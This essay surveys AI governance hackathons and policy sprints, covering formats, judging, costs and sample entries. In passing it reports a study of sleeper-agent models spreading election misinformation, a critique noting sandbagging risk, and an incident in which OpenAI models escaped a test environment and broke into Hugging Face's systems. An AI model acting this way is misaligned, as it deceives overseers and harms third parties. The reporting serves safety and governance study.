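# AI governance hackathons and policy sprints: can policy work be done in days?

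## What is an AI governance hackathon, and how does one run?

An AI governance hackathon is a short event, most often a weekend, at which small teams work on a problem in governing artificial intelligence, such as what the rules should be, who should enforce them, or how to check compliance. Participants pick a question from the organisers' list and find teammates if they came alone. By the deadline, they hand in a short policy document, or a piece of software with a report explaining it. Judges score the entries, and the best teams win prizes, usually a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Student societies, nonprofits and think tanks have run such events since at least 2022, and many of the events are open to people with no policy experience.

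The hackathon format comes from software. *The Future of Hackathon Research and Practice* (Falk, Nolte and colleagues, 2022) traces it to the early 2000s, when mostly junior developers formed ad-hoc teams and coded in exchange for pizza and perhaps the prospect of a job. The paper defines a hackathon as a time-bounded, participant-driven event with a specific goal, at which teams try to create an artefact to share with the other participants. The artefact can be a document or slides as well as software, so a weekend event spent writing about export controls qualifies.

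"Sprint" is a looser term than "hackathon". Apart Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, uses it on its *About* page for weekend research hackathons open to anyone. In policy circles, a policy sprint is any time-limited effort to produce proposals, and it may last months. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, designed the sprint described in *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation* for working professionals who could spare three or four hours a week.

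Participants usually write a policy memo, also called a policy brief, which is a short document that sets out a problem, the options and a recommendation for a named decision-maker. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reduces policy to two predictions, one about what the future is likely to be and one about how an intervention would change the odds. It argues that policy reports rarely make either prediction explicit, so decision-makers misread them.

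At other events, participants work on technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) defines as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Such work can show where policymakers need to step in or whether a policy option is feasible. It can also provide tools for enforcing rules, such as a way to verify what a data centre's chips are doing. Hackathon teams mostly try to build these enforcement tools.

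### One weekend, from Friday to Wednesday

Apart's AI x Democracy hackathon of 3–5 May 2024 is a good example of how these events run, because the organisers published a timetable beforehand and a tally afterwards. The task was to demonstrate, with working examples where possible, how AI could threaten democratic institutions. Apart published reading, project ideas and starter code in advance so that newcomers would not spend Saturday setting up.

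The event opened at 7 pm Central European Time on Friday with an introduction and an expert talk. People then formed teams of up to five, though they could also enter alone, and work began at 8:30 pm. Mentors were available throughout the weekend, and a second speaker gave a talk on Saturday. Teams had about 55 hours, until 4 am on Monday in Europe (7 pm on Sunday in California), to submit a PDF report that summarised their findings and discussed what they meant for AI safety. Judging started at the deadline, and the awards ceremony, with short talks from the teams, was scheduled for 5 pm on Wednesday, 61 hours later.

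Many people who sign up for a hackathon never submit anything. *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* (2024) reports that 153 people signed up and about 60 submitted work, for a total of 23 entries. Four outside judges and Apart's leadership picked four winners, who shared $2,000. Participants joined online or from nine locations, including London, Copenhagen, Hanoi and Cape Town.

The model relies heavily on those local sites. The central organiser provides the topic, speakers, judges, prizes and submission platform, and a local group provides a room and food. Sites are open for fewer hours than the online event runs. For a sprint in January 2026, Apart Research's *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* listed the Berkeley venue as open from 5 pm to 10 pm on Friday and from 10 am to 8 pm on Saturday and Sunday, a total of 25 hours.

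*Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* gives a frank account of one such site in 2026. The organiser, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, rented a house and had six weeks to prepare. Of 179 applicants, 33 came on the Friday. On Sunday, also a national election day, 24 were still working. Around 15 presented that evening, and 12 stayed until five in the morning to finish reports of four to eight pages. In total, 25 of the 33 submitted something. This is a far higher rate than among the online signups of 2024, but people who travel to a house to work with teammates are more committed to begin with. The site cost about $3,430, or $104 per participant, excluding the organiser's unpaid time and everything Apart paid for centrally.

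### Apart Research and where governance fits

Apart Research began running hackathons in autumn 2022, at first under the name Alignment Jam. Its 2023 funding application, *Six-month support for a Program Manager to organize and execute international AI*, lists 13 hackathons, over 900 participants and 168 projects. By November 2025, the totals had reached 45 hackathons, more than 5,000 participants and 485 research reports, according to *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI*. In October 2026, Apart Research reported over 50 sprints, 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects.

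The last jump looks odd because the number of projects more than tripled in under a year, while the number of sprints rose only from 45 to more than 50. Individual sprints have certainly grown, and the Global South event that included Bogotá drew 216 submissions on its own. But the earlier total is for "research reports" and the later one is for "sprint projects", which may not be the same thing. All these figures also come from Apart itself. Participant numbers depend heavily on who qualifies as a participant, since a single weekend had 153 signups and 60 submitters.

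Most of this activity has little to do with policy. LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, has an *Apart Research* index of posts by and about the organisation. It includes hackathons on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on testing AI systems and on overseeing them. Only AI x Democracy has a governance theme, but the index is incomplete. A report template (Alignment Jam, 2023) comes from an AI governance hackathon in March 2023, where teams chose a set case and wrote a proposal. That April, Renan Araujo, who worked at Condor Camp at the time, ran a governance event with Apart for about 30 people. Condor Camp was a talent-search programme for Brazilian university students. In support of Apart's funding application, Araujo called the event "technically, an ideathon". Apart supplied the questions, speakers and mentors, which Condor Camp could not have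 managed alone. Apart's programme has continued to include governance, sometimes as the subject of a whole weekend and sometimes as one theme among several, as in the Global South sprint.

### How far the formats differ

Outside Apart, "policy hackathon" covers events that share little beyond a deadline and a panel of judges. Columbia Effective Altruism and Roosevelt Institute held one for students on a Saturday in April 2022, with ten hours for both the work itself and panels and workshops on AI governance and policy writing. BlueDot Impact's *Governing AI in the Wild*, a one-day event in Toronto, offered five streams, all on issues that arise once an AI system is in use, such as crisis response and accountability for harm.

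Berkeley AI Safety Initiative's *US AI Policy Hackathon* (2026) had two rounds. In the first, pairs of students wrote only the executive summary of a brief on deepfakes and elections, data centres, or export controls. Finalists then expanded theirs into a full brief and presented it in Berkeley, with their travel paid. This is a sensible way to save work for both sides, since the judges read two pages per team and only the teams with a real chance write the long version. The event page lists 327 attendees, but that figure comes from the registration site and is not a count of entries. At Carnegie Mellon University, Carnegie AI Safety Initiative's *Pittsburgh AI Policy Hackathon, hosted by CASI* followed a similar plan in April 2026, with a local final.

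Chatham House's *Young people generate ideas for AI adoption in ‘policy hackathon’* (2026) describes a smaller, more closed hackathon. Twenty-two members of the London think tank's youth community worked online on proposals for the fictional country of Valdoria. They considered how a government could benefit from using AI, not how it should regulate it. The winning team of four proposed "Guardian Angel", a system that would spot security risks by analysing how ministry employees access files and systems.

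| Organiser | Time allowed | Who could enter | What teams produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Effective Altruism and Roosevelt Institute | 10 hours | Students, in teams of 1–4 | Policy memo |
| BlueDot Impact (Toronto) | One day | Applicants approved by the hosts | Policy brief |
| Chatham House | 10 days, online | Members of its youth community | Proposal for a fictional country |
| Carnegie AI Safety Initiative | 10 days, then a final four days later | Students in greater Pittsburgh, alone or in pairs | Brief of under 1,500 words |
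| Berkeley AI Safety Initiative | 10 days, then a final about four weeks later | US students and recent graduates, in pairs | Two-page summary, then a full brief |

Apart's organisers would object to nearly every row. They advise others never to run past a weekend, because people with jobs stay away when rivals can also work on weekdays, and because participants given three weeks tend to put in fewer hours than those given two days. They also advise against anything shorter than two days, because they found their own one-day events useful for little except brainstorming. That experience comes from research pilots, where a team may not have working code until Sunday morning, so it may not apply to a two-page memo, which two students can plausibly draft in a day, whatever its quality.

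The fictional settings also involve a trade-off. The Pittsburgh organisers planned to build their prompts around props such as a fake newspaper article or a mock Congressional memo, to make the problem concrete. An invented scenario also spares beginners from having to learn a real country's law in a week. But a proposal written for the fictional Valdoria needs more work before a real ministry could use it. The Toronto organisers instead named real recipients in advance. They promised to send a report on the winning briefs to Canada's industry department, the office of its AI minister and EU policy organisations, though this didn't guarantee that anyone there would read it.

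### Proposals and tools

Teams make either a written proposal or a working tool. The Berkeley organisers told applicants that they would write "policy briefs, not computer code". *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* called for engineers, researchers and developers to build verification and monitoring systems, and required no background in governance research.

Building a technical tool and writing a policy brief require skills that barely overlap. A tool that proves a company has complied with a rule, without exposing the company's secrets, takes knowledge of cryptography or hardware to build. Writing a brief means finding good evidence quickly, working out which body has the authority to act, and anticipating who will object. Some projects fall in between, such as several AI x Democracy entries that were software demonstrations meant to inform policy, but a team still tends to be strong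 in only one set of skills.

Judging also differs, although the published criteria can be similar. For written work, Berkeley's *Policy Brief Submission and Formatting* lists completeness, groundedness (whether the recommendation rests on quality sources), originality and feasibility, and requires anonymous entries. The Asia-Pacific Democracy Initiative's *AI Policy Hackathon*, a two-day event with no date yet, plans a 20-point rubric, with five points each for feasibility, technical accuracy, impact and clarity. An AI system would screen the memos before human judges see them. For technical work, *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of more than 40 judges scoring novelty, impact, rigour and clarity.

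The two cases differ in how much a judge can check. Teams at the biosecurity event submitted a short write-up, with code and data where they had any, so a judge could run any code and see whether it did what the team claimed. Under the Berkeley feasibility criterion, judges assess whether a recommendation is "likely to improve the current situation", which they cannot test in an afternoon. Their score is an informed guess about how agencies, companies and courts would behave, and it depends heavily on who the judge is. Some tools could do harm if published, so the biosecurity organisers planned to review entries for dangerous information before release and to hold back code that would make misuse easier.

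### What organisers want from the events

Organisers give three reasons for running hackathons. They want usable ideas, which is why Toronto promised to publish its winners' briefs and send them to officials. They want to train people, as Columbia did with its workshops on policy writing. And they want to recruit, sometimes by fast-tracking top teams for a job or fellowship, with a guaranteed interview or a place in a later stage of selection.

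Organisers weight these differently. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI* describes the weekends first as a filter for talent, in which many people can take part but, by design, few move on to longer programmes, and second as a source of research. Partner organisations can also commission a hackathon on a topic they care about, to see what ideas and people turn up. Araujo, who gave money to Apart after running the Brazilian event, similarly thought that the governance questions had been relevant and the quality of the output was uncertain, but that output was probably not the core of the hackathons' impact.

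## What have these events produced, and how good is it?

The strongest entries that organisers have published are mostly demonstrations and tools, and their main weakness is that they weren't tested after the weekend ended. Written proposals are harder to assess because judges' published comments on them tend to be short and kind. The most detailed scores come from one judge who reviewed eight reports and rated the method in five of them below Apart's standard for solid weekend work.

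### Demonstrations and tools

US federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a new rule, and anyone can comment. At AI x Democracy in 2024, Sam Patterson, Jeremy Dolan and two teammates used AI to attack this system by generating realistic comments in bulk and forging more polished ones in the name of influential organisations. For the forgeries, they used a tool that put the text on letterhead with the organisation's logo. They then showed a mix of real and AI-written comments to 38 people, who were often unsure which were which.

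The project was one of the four winners. Bart Bussmann, who reviewed it, wrote that it "shows a real concrete threat to the democratic process". Esben Kran of Apart thought the team had enough for a paper, and suggested that agencies might have to defend themselves by looking for bursts of comments from similar internet addresses. The survey is weaker evidence than these remarks imply, because a sample of 38 people could easily miss a modest ability to spot fakes. But the demonstration doesn't depend much on the survey, because if four people can build a system for forging comments in a weekend, a lobbying firm can too.

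The other three winners were also experiments or demonstrations, not policy memos. One team tested whether a method for removing hazardous knowledge from models holds up under attack. Another built a tool that finds misinformation in a text and writes a correction and a more effective lie. The third team studied "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, and had them spread misinformation near elections.

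The Technical AI Governance Challenge, which ran from 30 January to 1 February 2026, asked participants more directly for work a regulator could use. Its five tracks covered verifying hardware, proving compliance without revealing secrets, measuring computing power against risk thresholds, checking international agreements, and spotting dangerous capabilities in research before publication.

Li Chen and Kim entered a watermark for AI-written text, with Article 50 of the EU AI Act in mind. That article requires ways to tell whether AI produced a piece of content. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In their method, a secret key sorts the model's vocabulary into seven groups, which look random to anyone without the key. Each new token must come from one of the two groups that follow the previous token's group in a fixed cycle. About two in seven pairs of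 neighbouring tokens fit this pattern by chance in ordinary text, compared with nearly all pairs in watermarked text. Someone with the key can therefore flag any text in which more than half the pairs fit, without access to the model.

In tests on 173 prompts with a small open model, the method caught every watermarked text and flagged no others. The watermark made the text slightly less natural, raising perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the wording, from about 3.8 to 4.2. It also remains detectable after a fair amount of editing. Each token belongs to two pairs, so replacing a random fraction *d* of the tokens leaves (1 − *d*)² of the pairs intact, and two-sevenths of the broken pairs still fit by chance. The share of fitting pairs falls to one half only when *d* reaches about 45%. In the experiments, detection stayed above 96% with 30% of tokens replaced.

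This is a lot for a weekend, but it does seem to have been done in one. Apart's listing of the project is dated 2 February, the day after the event closed, and gives the same headline results. Li Chen and Kim wrote their longer account afterwards, in an Apart follow-on programme. They do not mention a prize or a judge's score, and Apart had warned participants that it could not promise everyone written feedback.

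They acknowledge the biggest gap, which is that they did not test the watermark against another AI rewriting the text. That is the obvious way to remove it, and much easier than swapping words at random. Their formula puts the risk of a false alarm at about 0.01% for a text of 100 tokens, but it assumes that unmarked words fall into the groups at random. The experiment can't confirm a rate that low, since zero errors in 173 texts rules out only rates above roughly 1.7% (at 95% confidence). *ChainMark*, a 2026 paper on a very similar watermark, recalibrates on real text to bring false alarms back to the 1% target, which suggests that natural language is less random than the formulas assume. *ChainMark* also covers three models, four subject areas and attacks by translation, a range of tests that a team would struggle to fit into two days.

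Some of the obstacles to turning this tool into a working rule are institutional. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a checker has to know which model's scheme to apply. Li Chen and Kim expect that getting AI companies to agree on a way to record this will be harder than the engineering. Someone would also have to decide who gets a copy of the key, because a regulator needs it to check texts, but anyone who holds it can forge the mark.

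Governance work can also win against technical entries. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes Coldron, an open dataset and governance analysis of attacks by armed groups in Colombia using modified commercial drones, which won one of three $1,000 prizes for Latin America. Apart recognised 13 of the 216 entries at that event, six as winners and the rest as honourable mentions, but it divided the winners' places by region, so the winners were not necessarily the six best entries. The Bogotá site spent about $310 for each finished report. Even if Apart's central costs made that several times higher, it would be very cheap for a usable dataset, though most reports don't produce something comparable to Coldron.

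### Written proposals

In June 2025, Apart and ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, ran a sprint to find faults in ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*. The plan's first phase is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence for 20 years. Criticising an existing document suits a short event because teams spend less time deciding what to write about.

Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces the abstract and review of one entry, in which Gideon Daniel Giftson T examines all six of the plan's policies. The entry finds vague definitions, technically unsound rules about what AI systems may be able to do, an unfair licensing scheme and no preparation for rare, extreme events. It also argues that states have too little reason to sign the proposed treaty. It recommends oversight that begins with chip manufacturing, and a moratorium on general AI systems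 until the tools for analysing them catch up.

The reviewer's one-sentence published comment calls the analysis thoughtful and picks out two points, the weak incentives to join the treaty and the risk of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Both are useful criticisms of the plan. The entry's recommendations are less convincing. A moratorium would also need states to sign up, so it has the same problem that the entry finds in the treaty. The review does not discuss whether the moratorium or the chip oversight could work.

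Experienced people don't necessarily get much further in two days. In February 2024 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage technology, brought 61 people, including mentors and judges, to San Francisco to design institutions for a world with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. They included researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI and a policy analyst from the US Department of Homeland Security. The group listed 36 goals, looked at which existing institutions served them, and narrowed the field to nine proposals (Erkers, 2024, *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon*). Teams drafted each institution, had others criticize it, and built a small prototype, such as a policy draft or a survey.

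Judges scored the results from 1 to 100 on impact, feasibility and the quality of the prototype. The winner, the Flourishing Foundation, would certify AI products that promote human well-being. It received $10,000 to develop the idea, and two runners-up received $5,000 each. One runner-up would coordinate public deliberation across countries, and the other would write scenarios of neglected AI futures. The other entries ranged from preparations for a world convention on AI to a software system for managing the Earth. Erkers calls the entries "institutional sketches", which is fair because the hard parts of founding an institution, such as finding a director and persuading others to accept its certificates, come later. That is presumably why the prizes were development grants.

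The most enthusiastic account of written work comes from outside AI. In *Online Child Safety at the MIT Policy Hackathon*, Lat describes judging a 48-hour challenge in which about a dozen teams of graduate students designed a federal approach to protecting children online. The winners, Team Hotfix, sorted 146 state bills and congressional testimonies by policy mechanism, then matched the mechanisms to patterns of harm in nearly 68,000 online sessions by young people. They also compared laws that courts had struck down with laws that had survived, and concluded that rules about a platform's design hold up better than rules about its content. They published the data in an open dashboard.

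That is far more than an opinion memo, and a legislative aide could use the database even without agreeing with the proposal. But the team had a head start because the challenge's sponsor, the Integrity Institute, gave participants its own tracker of technology bills. Lat works for the Institute. The account covers the top two teams in detail, praises the rest and names no weakness in any entry. It is good evidence of what the best team in a strong field can do with prepared data, but it doesn't show how good the lower-ranked entries were.

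### How good is a typical entry?

Apart and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, ran the AI Incident Response Sprint on 11–13 September 2026 in response to an incident that July. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party on their own. The sprint's aim was to turn the public evidence into response methods that defenders and regulators could use (*AI Incident Response Sprint*, 2026).

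The sprint drew 971 sign-ups and 234 entries, or about one entry for every four sign-ups, up from about one for every seven at AI x Democracy. Several people can share an entry, so neither ratio is a completion rate, and the increase may only mean that teams became smaller.

*Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight of the 234. Apart asks each judge for three scores from 1 to 5: impact (how much the work would matter if it succeeded), execution (how soundly the team carried it out), and presentation (how clearly the report explains it). A 3 means "solid hackathon work", the level Apart expects from a competent team in a weekend. Apart expects at most 5–10% of projects to earn a 5 on any one score. As Schipper reads the rubric, a team that doesn't acknowledge its limitations cannot get a 3 on execution.

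These were Schipper's scores on a first pass:

| | Reports scoring 1 | Scoring 2 | Scoring 3 | Scoring 4 | Scoring 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Execution | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.38 |
| Presentation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.88 |

Execution was the weakest of the three scores, with five of the eight reports below 3. Schipper thought two of the eight "stood up properly" and considered this normal for a weekend event that required no background in incident response. The absence of 5s means little, because if 5–10% of projects deserve a 5 on a given score, a group of eight would contain none about half the time.

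These scores come from one judge and cover only eight reports, about 3% of the total, so any conclusion is tentative. Schipper later reconsidered some of the scores, and not all of the sprint's entries were policy work. I still expect reports from other events to be stronger in ideas and writing than in method, because checking is the easiest step to skip when people are working late. A 3 is also judged by the standard of weekend work, and a ministry would ask for more before acting on a report.

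### What a score is worth

Apart told judges to allow 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written feedback. At that rate, judging all 234 entries once takes 78 to 117 hours. If each judge took eight reports, Apart would need about 30 judges to cover every entry once, and twice as many for each entry to have two judges.

In half an hour, a judge can see whether a report is clear and its idea is interesting, but can't rerun an experiment or check the sources behind a legal argument. Even attentive judges miss things. Kran advised the team behind the forged comments to show the spread in their data, then added a note after finding that they already had, in an appendix.

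Some organisers screen entries before judging. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, had 4,413 registrations for Find Evil!, a hackathon on AI tools for incident response. It sent the judges entries from only 123 of the 291 teams that finished with working code.

Schipper also worried about becoming more lenient through the evening, and used a short script to compare scores for the first four reports with those for the last four. The average presentation score had risen from 2.50 to 3.25, while impact had risen by 0.50 and execution by 0.25. Schipper concluded that the scoring standard had shifted.

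The scores alone don't establish that, because the later reports may have been better written. Shuffling the same eight presentation scores at random produces a gap of at least 0.75, in either direction, about half the time. The better evidence is that Schipper then reread the first four reports and decided that two of those readings had been too harsh. If a careful judge using the rubric can misjudge two reports out of four, a half-point difference between two teams should not decide a prize, let alone a job. Giving each judge the reports in a different order, and each report to at least two judges, would help but would double the judging hours.

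### When AI writes the entry

AI can now draft a competent-looking policy memo in minutes. Who wrote an entry matters little if the organiser wants ideas and someone has checked the text, but it matters a great deal if the organiser wants to find talented people. Apart's talent filter, which *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI* calls "rigorous output-based filtering", works only if good submissions are harder for weak candidates to produce than for strong ones.

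Organisers have published little about AI-written entries, and nobody seems to have measured how common they are. None of the three scores that Schipper describes measures how much of the work is the team's own. AI help has probably weakened the presentation score most as a sign of skill, since clear prose and a tidy layout now take almost no effort. It can also distort the other scores because, as Schipper warns, a well-made PDF makes the method seem sounder.

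Schipper asked of every report whether an outsider could check the central claim, whether the team had read the primary sources or only the news coverage, and whether the team acknowledged what it had not shown. The answers counted only towards execution. This defence works well against polish but less well against AI, which can write a plausible paragraph on limitations when asked.

The *Judging Criteria* for a competition outside AI governance set a tougher test, favouring entries that are "meaningfully better" than what an off-the-shelf AI research tool would produce on the same questions. The test suits policy hackathons with set topics, such as Berkeley's, because the organisers could generate one AI memo per topic and give it to the judges as a baseline. It would take more work at events where every team picks its own problem.

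A live final is a simpler check. When students present their brief to judges, as Berkeley's finalists do, the judges can ask why they rejected the alternatives or where a figure came from. Someone who has only pasted in a memo will find those questions hard to answer. But questioning each of 234 teams for ten minutes would take another 39 hours, so only finalists are likely to be questioned.

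## Which parts of policy work fit into a few days?

In a few days, a team can demonstrate a problem, criticise an existing plan or draft advice for an official, if someone on the team already knows the subject and the government in question. It can't consult the people a rule would affect, write a law that will hold up in court, or win over a minister in that time. No organiser of an AI governance hackathon seems to have shown that a government adopted a team's proposal, so the argument for working this quickly is based mostly on how officials work.

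### From spotting an issue to changing the law

The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, makes that case in the same essay that reduces policy to two predictions. The essay divides central government policymaking into the eight stages below. The last column is a rough judgement based on the events described so far, and isn't the Swift Centre's.

| Stage | What happens | Can outsiders do it in days? |
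|---|---|---|
| Identification | Someone notices an issue | Often, if evidence exists or is quick to produce |
| Oxygen | Campaigners, researchers or companies publicise it | They can write the first report, but publicity takes longer |
| Monitoring | Officials start to pay attention | No |
| Escalation | Officials write to senior leaders about it | No, though a clear brief may help them |
| Steer | A leader says to ignore it, watch it or bring options | No |
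| Advice | Officials set out options and recommend one | They can write a draft, if they know the subject and the department |
| Decision | The leader chooses | No |
| Implementation | Officials draft law, build a business case or consult | They can write a first draft of a text at most |

Weekend teams have done best at the first stage. The forged public comments of 2024 are the clearest example, because a working demonstration shows that a threat exists and a team can build one without anyone's permission. Some later stages are quick, and a leader can give direction in a minute, but outsiders can't do them because they happen inside government.

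According to the Swift Centre, most AI safety policy work stays in the first two stages and reads like a literature review of technical risks, followed by broad suggestions that avoid the difficult parts of implementation. That is little use to an official who must recommend something within 48 hours and has 15 minutes to read. The Centre therefore advises outsiders to skip ahead and hand over finished advice, or even a drafted law, in the form a minister would get from officials. A finished draft goes through fewer handovers, at each of which someone may misunderstand the idea or give it a low priority. Departments are also short of staff and busy with crises, so they may welcome a document they can use at once.

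The essay describes this approach as "incredibly successful" in its author's experience, but gives no examples. It also notes that the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank, has published the same type of report for years, yet has far more influence when its friends in the Conservative Party are in government. This is a good argument against relying on the approach, because if access matters that much, an official may leave a brilliant four-page memo from strangers unread and ask someone familiar instead.

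An official who writes advice in 48 hours has often worked on the subject for months, so their speed is a poor guide to what a hackathon team can do. The official knows which powers the minister already has, can ask the department's lawyers, and remembers what companies said in the last consultation. A student team starts the weekend with none of this. AI tools can now find the relevant statutes in minutes, but they can't find out what a department tried and dropped if nobody published it.

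The Swift Centre avoided part of this problem in its own 2026 competition by doing the research for entrants. Its forecasters supplied five forecasts with their reasoning, on the autonomy of AI agents, jobs in finance and IT, a possible AI market crash, autonomous weapons and biological threats. Entrants chose one forecast, set out up to three options with their costs and risks, and recommended one to a named political leader. They used a short template modelled on the advice British ministers receive. This left entrants to judge what to do, which is the part of policy work people can most usefully practise at a short event.

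The competition itself was scheduled to run for about five weeks, though. The Swift Centre planned to send out the materials at the start of March and set a deadline of 6 April. It received 29 entries, including one on India's exposure to a crash in AI chips and another on British military doctrine for autonomous weapons. The judges had experience in energy, national security, the armed forces, international affairs and AI policy. The organiser promised to help the best entrants get their advice to decision-makers. The results post doesn't name any official who had read an entry, and the Swift Centre doesn't appear to have reported any uptake since.

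Fictional settings avoid the problem differently, by removing most of the last stage. At the Chatham House event, one team proposed a platform to connect Valdoria's fragmented health and social care systems. In a real country, the team would have to deal with privacy law, existing software contracts and hospitals that don't want to change. Rowan Wilkinson of Chatham House said participants had to wrestle with how to expand such technologies openly and democratically while keeping them secure and affordable. This is good practice in seeing the difficulties, but resolving them takes facts that an invented country doesn't have.

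### What organisers worry about

Tufts AI Safety, a university group near Boston, acknowledges that students "cannot solve complex governance problems in a single weekend". It planned a two-day hackathon with a technology group at the university's Fletcher School, with $3,000 in prizes for briefs on international governance or on AI's role in cyber, chemical and biological risks.

The organisers expected some teams to propose technically impossible things. They also expected generic proposals from teams that took on problems that were too big, and international agreements with no means of enforcement. They noted that the last two often go together, because a broad proposal tends to be vague about who will enforce it.

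Their main remedy was a panel of judges from technical and policy backgrounds, with criteria that require a proposal to be both technically feasible and diplomatically viable. They also encouraged people from different disciplines to team up. Mixed teams should catch unworkable ideas earlier, because an engineer on the team can say on Saturday morning that a monitoring scheme won't work, while judges can't assess it until the brief is written.

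Enforcement is harder to fix in a few days. A team can write in one sentence that inspectors will visit data centres, but working out why a government would let them in takes much longer. The moratorium proposed in the critique of *A Narrow Path* had this gap. Setting a narrow question in advance, with a named decision-maker, would probably help more than strict judging.

The Tufts organisers' main defence is that they care more about changing participants' careers than about the briefs. They still expect the briefs to stress-test current ideas, which is a more realistic goal for two days than writing a new treaty.

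Apart advises against one-day events, but for policy work, which days an event covers may matter as much as how many. The people who could tell a team whether an agency already has the power the team wants to create usually aren't at work on Sunday. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge policy hackathon* ran from Thursday 14 to Saturday 16 May 2026, and its advisers included a professor of technology policy and a coordinator from the university's Centre for Science and Policy. Having two working days and advisers to ask doesn't replace a consultation, but it can keep a team from working on a law that already exists.

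### Bringing the experts to the weekend

Organisers can also recruit people who already have the knowledge. AI-Plans' *AI Safety Law-a-Thon*, a hybrid event in London on 25–26 October 2025, paired lawyers with technical AI safety researchers. The teams worked on who should pay when AI causes harm, using EU law and real contract terms.

One challenge concerned a test that courts might use when a company adapts a large developer's model and the adapted version harms someone. A court might run the original model, fail to reproduce the harm, and blame the company that adapted it. The teams had to explain why this test can lead courts to blame the wrong party, and to plan the evidence that would prevent that mistake. The task required both members of each pair, because the lawyer knows how courts assign liability and the researcher knows how a model can have a rare failure that a test doesn't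 reveal.

A commenter with a legal background doubted that in-demand professionals would give up a weekend for organisers with no obvious credentials. The commenter also saw no reading list and feared "a nice social that does not get substantial things done". Katalina, the organiser who replied, had long experience in the industry and had recruited most of the lawyers through a personal network and professional channels. AI-Plans had already run hackathons with well-known AI safety researchers as judges. Confirmed participants would receive preparatory materials.

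The commenter's fear about attendance was mostly wrong, at least about lawyers. The announcement, *AI Safety Law-a-thon*, reports that more than 45 lawyers signed up, many of them senior, when the organiser had expected mostly law students. The event still needed at least 40 technical people, even though they could attend free, and the organiser asked readers who liked the idea what had stopped them from registering.

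The event page now lists 140 attendees, but that number comes from the registration site, so it doesn't show how many stayed for both days or finished a report. It's also still unclear whether the second fear, that nothing substantial would get done, came true, because AI-Plans doesn't seem to have published the teams' work. That's a pity, because the format is one of the more promising ones. A pair of specialists can draw on years of knowledge over a weekend, so the short deadline limits them less than it limits beginners.

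### Ten weeks, seven months, half a year

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives its authors much longer. For its 2024 sprint on AI legislation, FAS closed applications on 29 March and planned to start in mid-April. Its page of finished memos, *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024), is dated 4 March, probably when the call went up, since applications were still open then. But the page also mentions the Senate's AI roadmap, which came out on 15 May. The sprint therefore took at least ten weeks from call to memos, and possibly much longer.

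Eight weeks of drafting at three to four hours a week comes to 24–32 hours, so the authors may not have worked many more hours than a hackathon team. Apart's Berkeley venue was open for nearly that long over one weekend. But spreading the hours over two months gives a mentor time to read a draft and the author time to ask a congressional aide whether the idea is already in a bill.

FAS also chose its authors before they started writing. It looked for subject experts, ideally with policy experience, and offered them individual mentoring, meetings with veteran policymakers, technical editing and $1,500 per accepted proposal. This produced 15 memos: six on education, four on innovation, three on safety and trust, and two on healthcare.

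One of the education memos, included with a press release by the Federation of American Scientists (2024), proposes a programme to test AI teaching tools quickly within the Institute of Education Sciences, a federal research body. It names existing federal programmes, explains why they fall short, and borrows methods from the fast approval of urgently needed drugs. But it leaves open whether Congress should pass a new bill or add the programme to one already under way. A weekend team is unlikely to settle that question when a mentored team with weeks to work did not.

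None of this shows that the memos changed the law. FAS told applicants that it would work with legislative partners but couldn't guarantee that anyone would take up a recommendation. In September 2024 it announced that three AI bills it had endorsed had passed a House committee, but there is no public evidence that any of them came from a memo. The bills covered AI research at institutions that serve under-represented groups, resources for small businesses, and AI education. The education bill is close to the subject of several memos, but FAS said only that it had endorsed the bills on their merits, and claimed no credit for writing them. The research bill was mainly meant to put into law and expand a National Science Foundation programme that the education memo lists as already running.

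The next open sprint from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was slower still. The *Policy Sprint*, run with the Kapor Foundation as part of a two-year initiative on fairness in AI, closed for proposals on 20 November 2025. FAS published the resulting agenda, *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026), almost seven months later, on 11 June 2026. Applicants had to name the government body that should act, explain why it was the right one, list the laws and programmes that already applied, and describe their experience of policy work. An official knows these things before the 48 hours begin. Successful applicants received editorial guidance and $2,000 per memo.

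The FAS fellowship on AI safety policy put more emphasis on what happens after the writing. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) says fellows worked part-time from January to June 2025, with mentoring and introductions to people in government and civil society. FAS presents six memos, one from each fellow, on subjects such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons and grants to help state governments deal with AI threats. This is slower than a hackathon, but fellows spent much of the six months on contacts and strategy, which the Swift Centre's remark about think tanks suggests are at least as important as the text.

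### After the deadline

Most hackathon teams have no such programme to go to. Pe-Than and Nolte (2018), in *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events*, point out that a project outside people's normal work can be hard to continue after the event, and that keeping up momentum and enthusiasm is also a challenge. Students who go back to their courses on Monday are likely to have both problems. Pe-Than and Nolte also note that little is known about the longer-term effects of hackathons.

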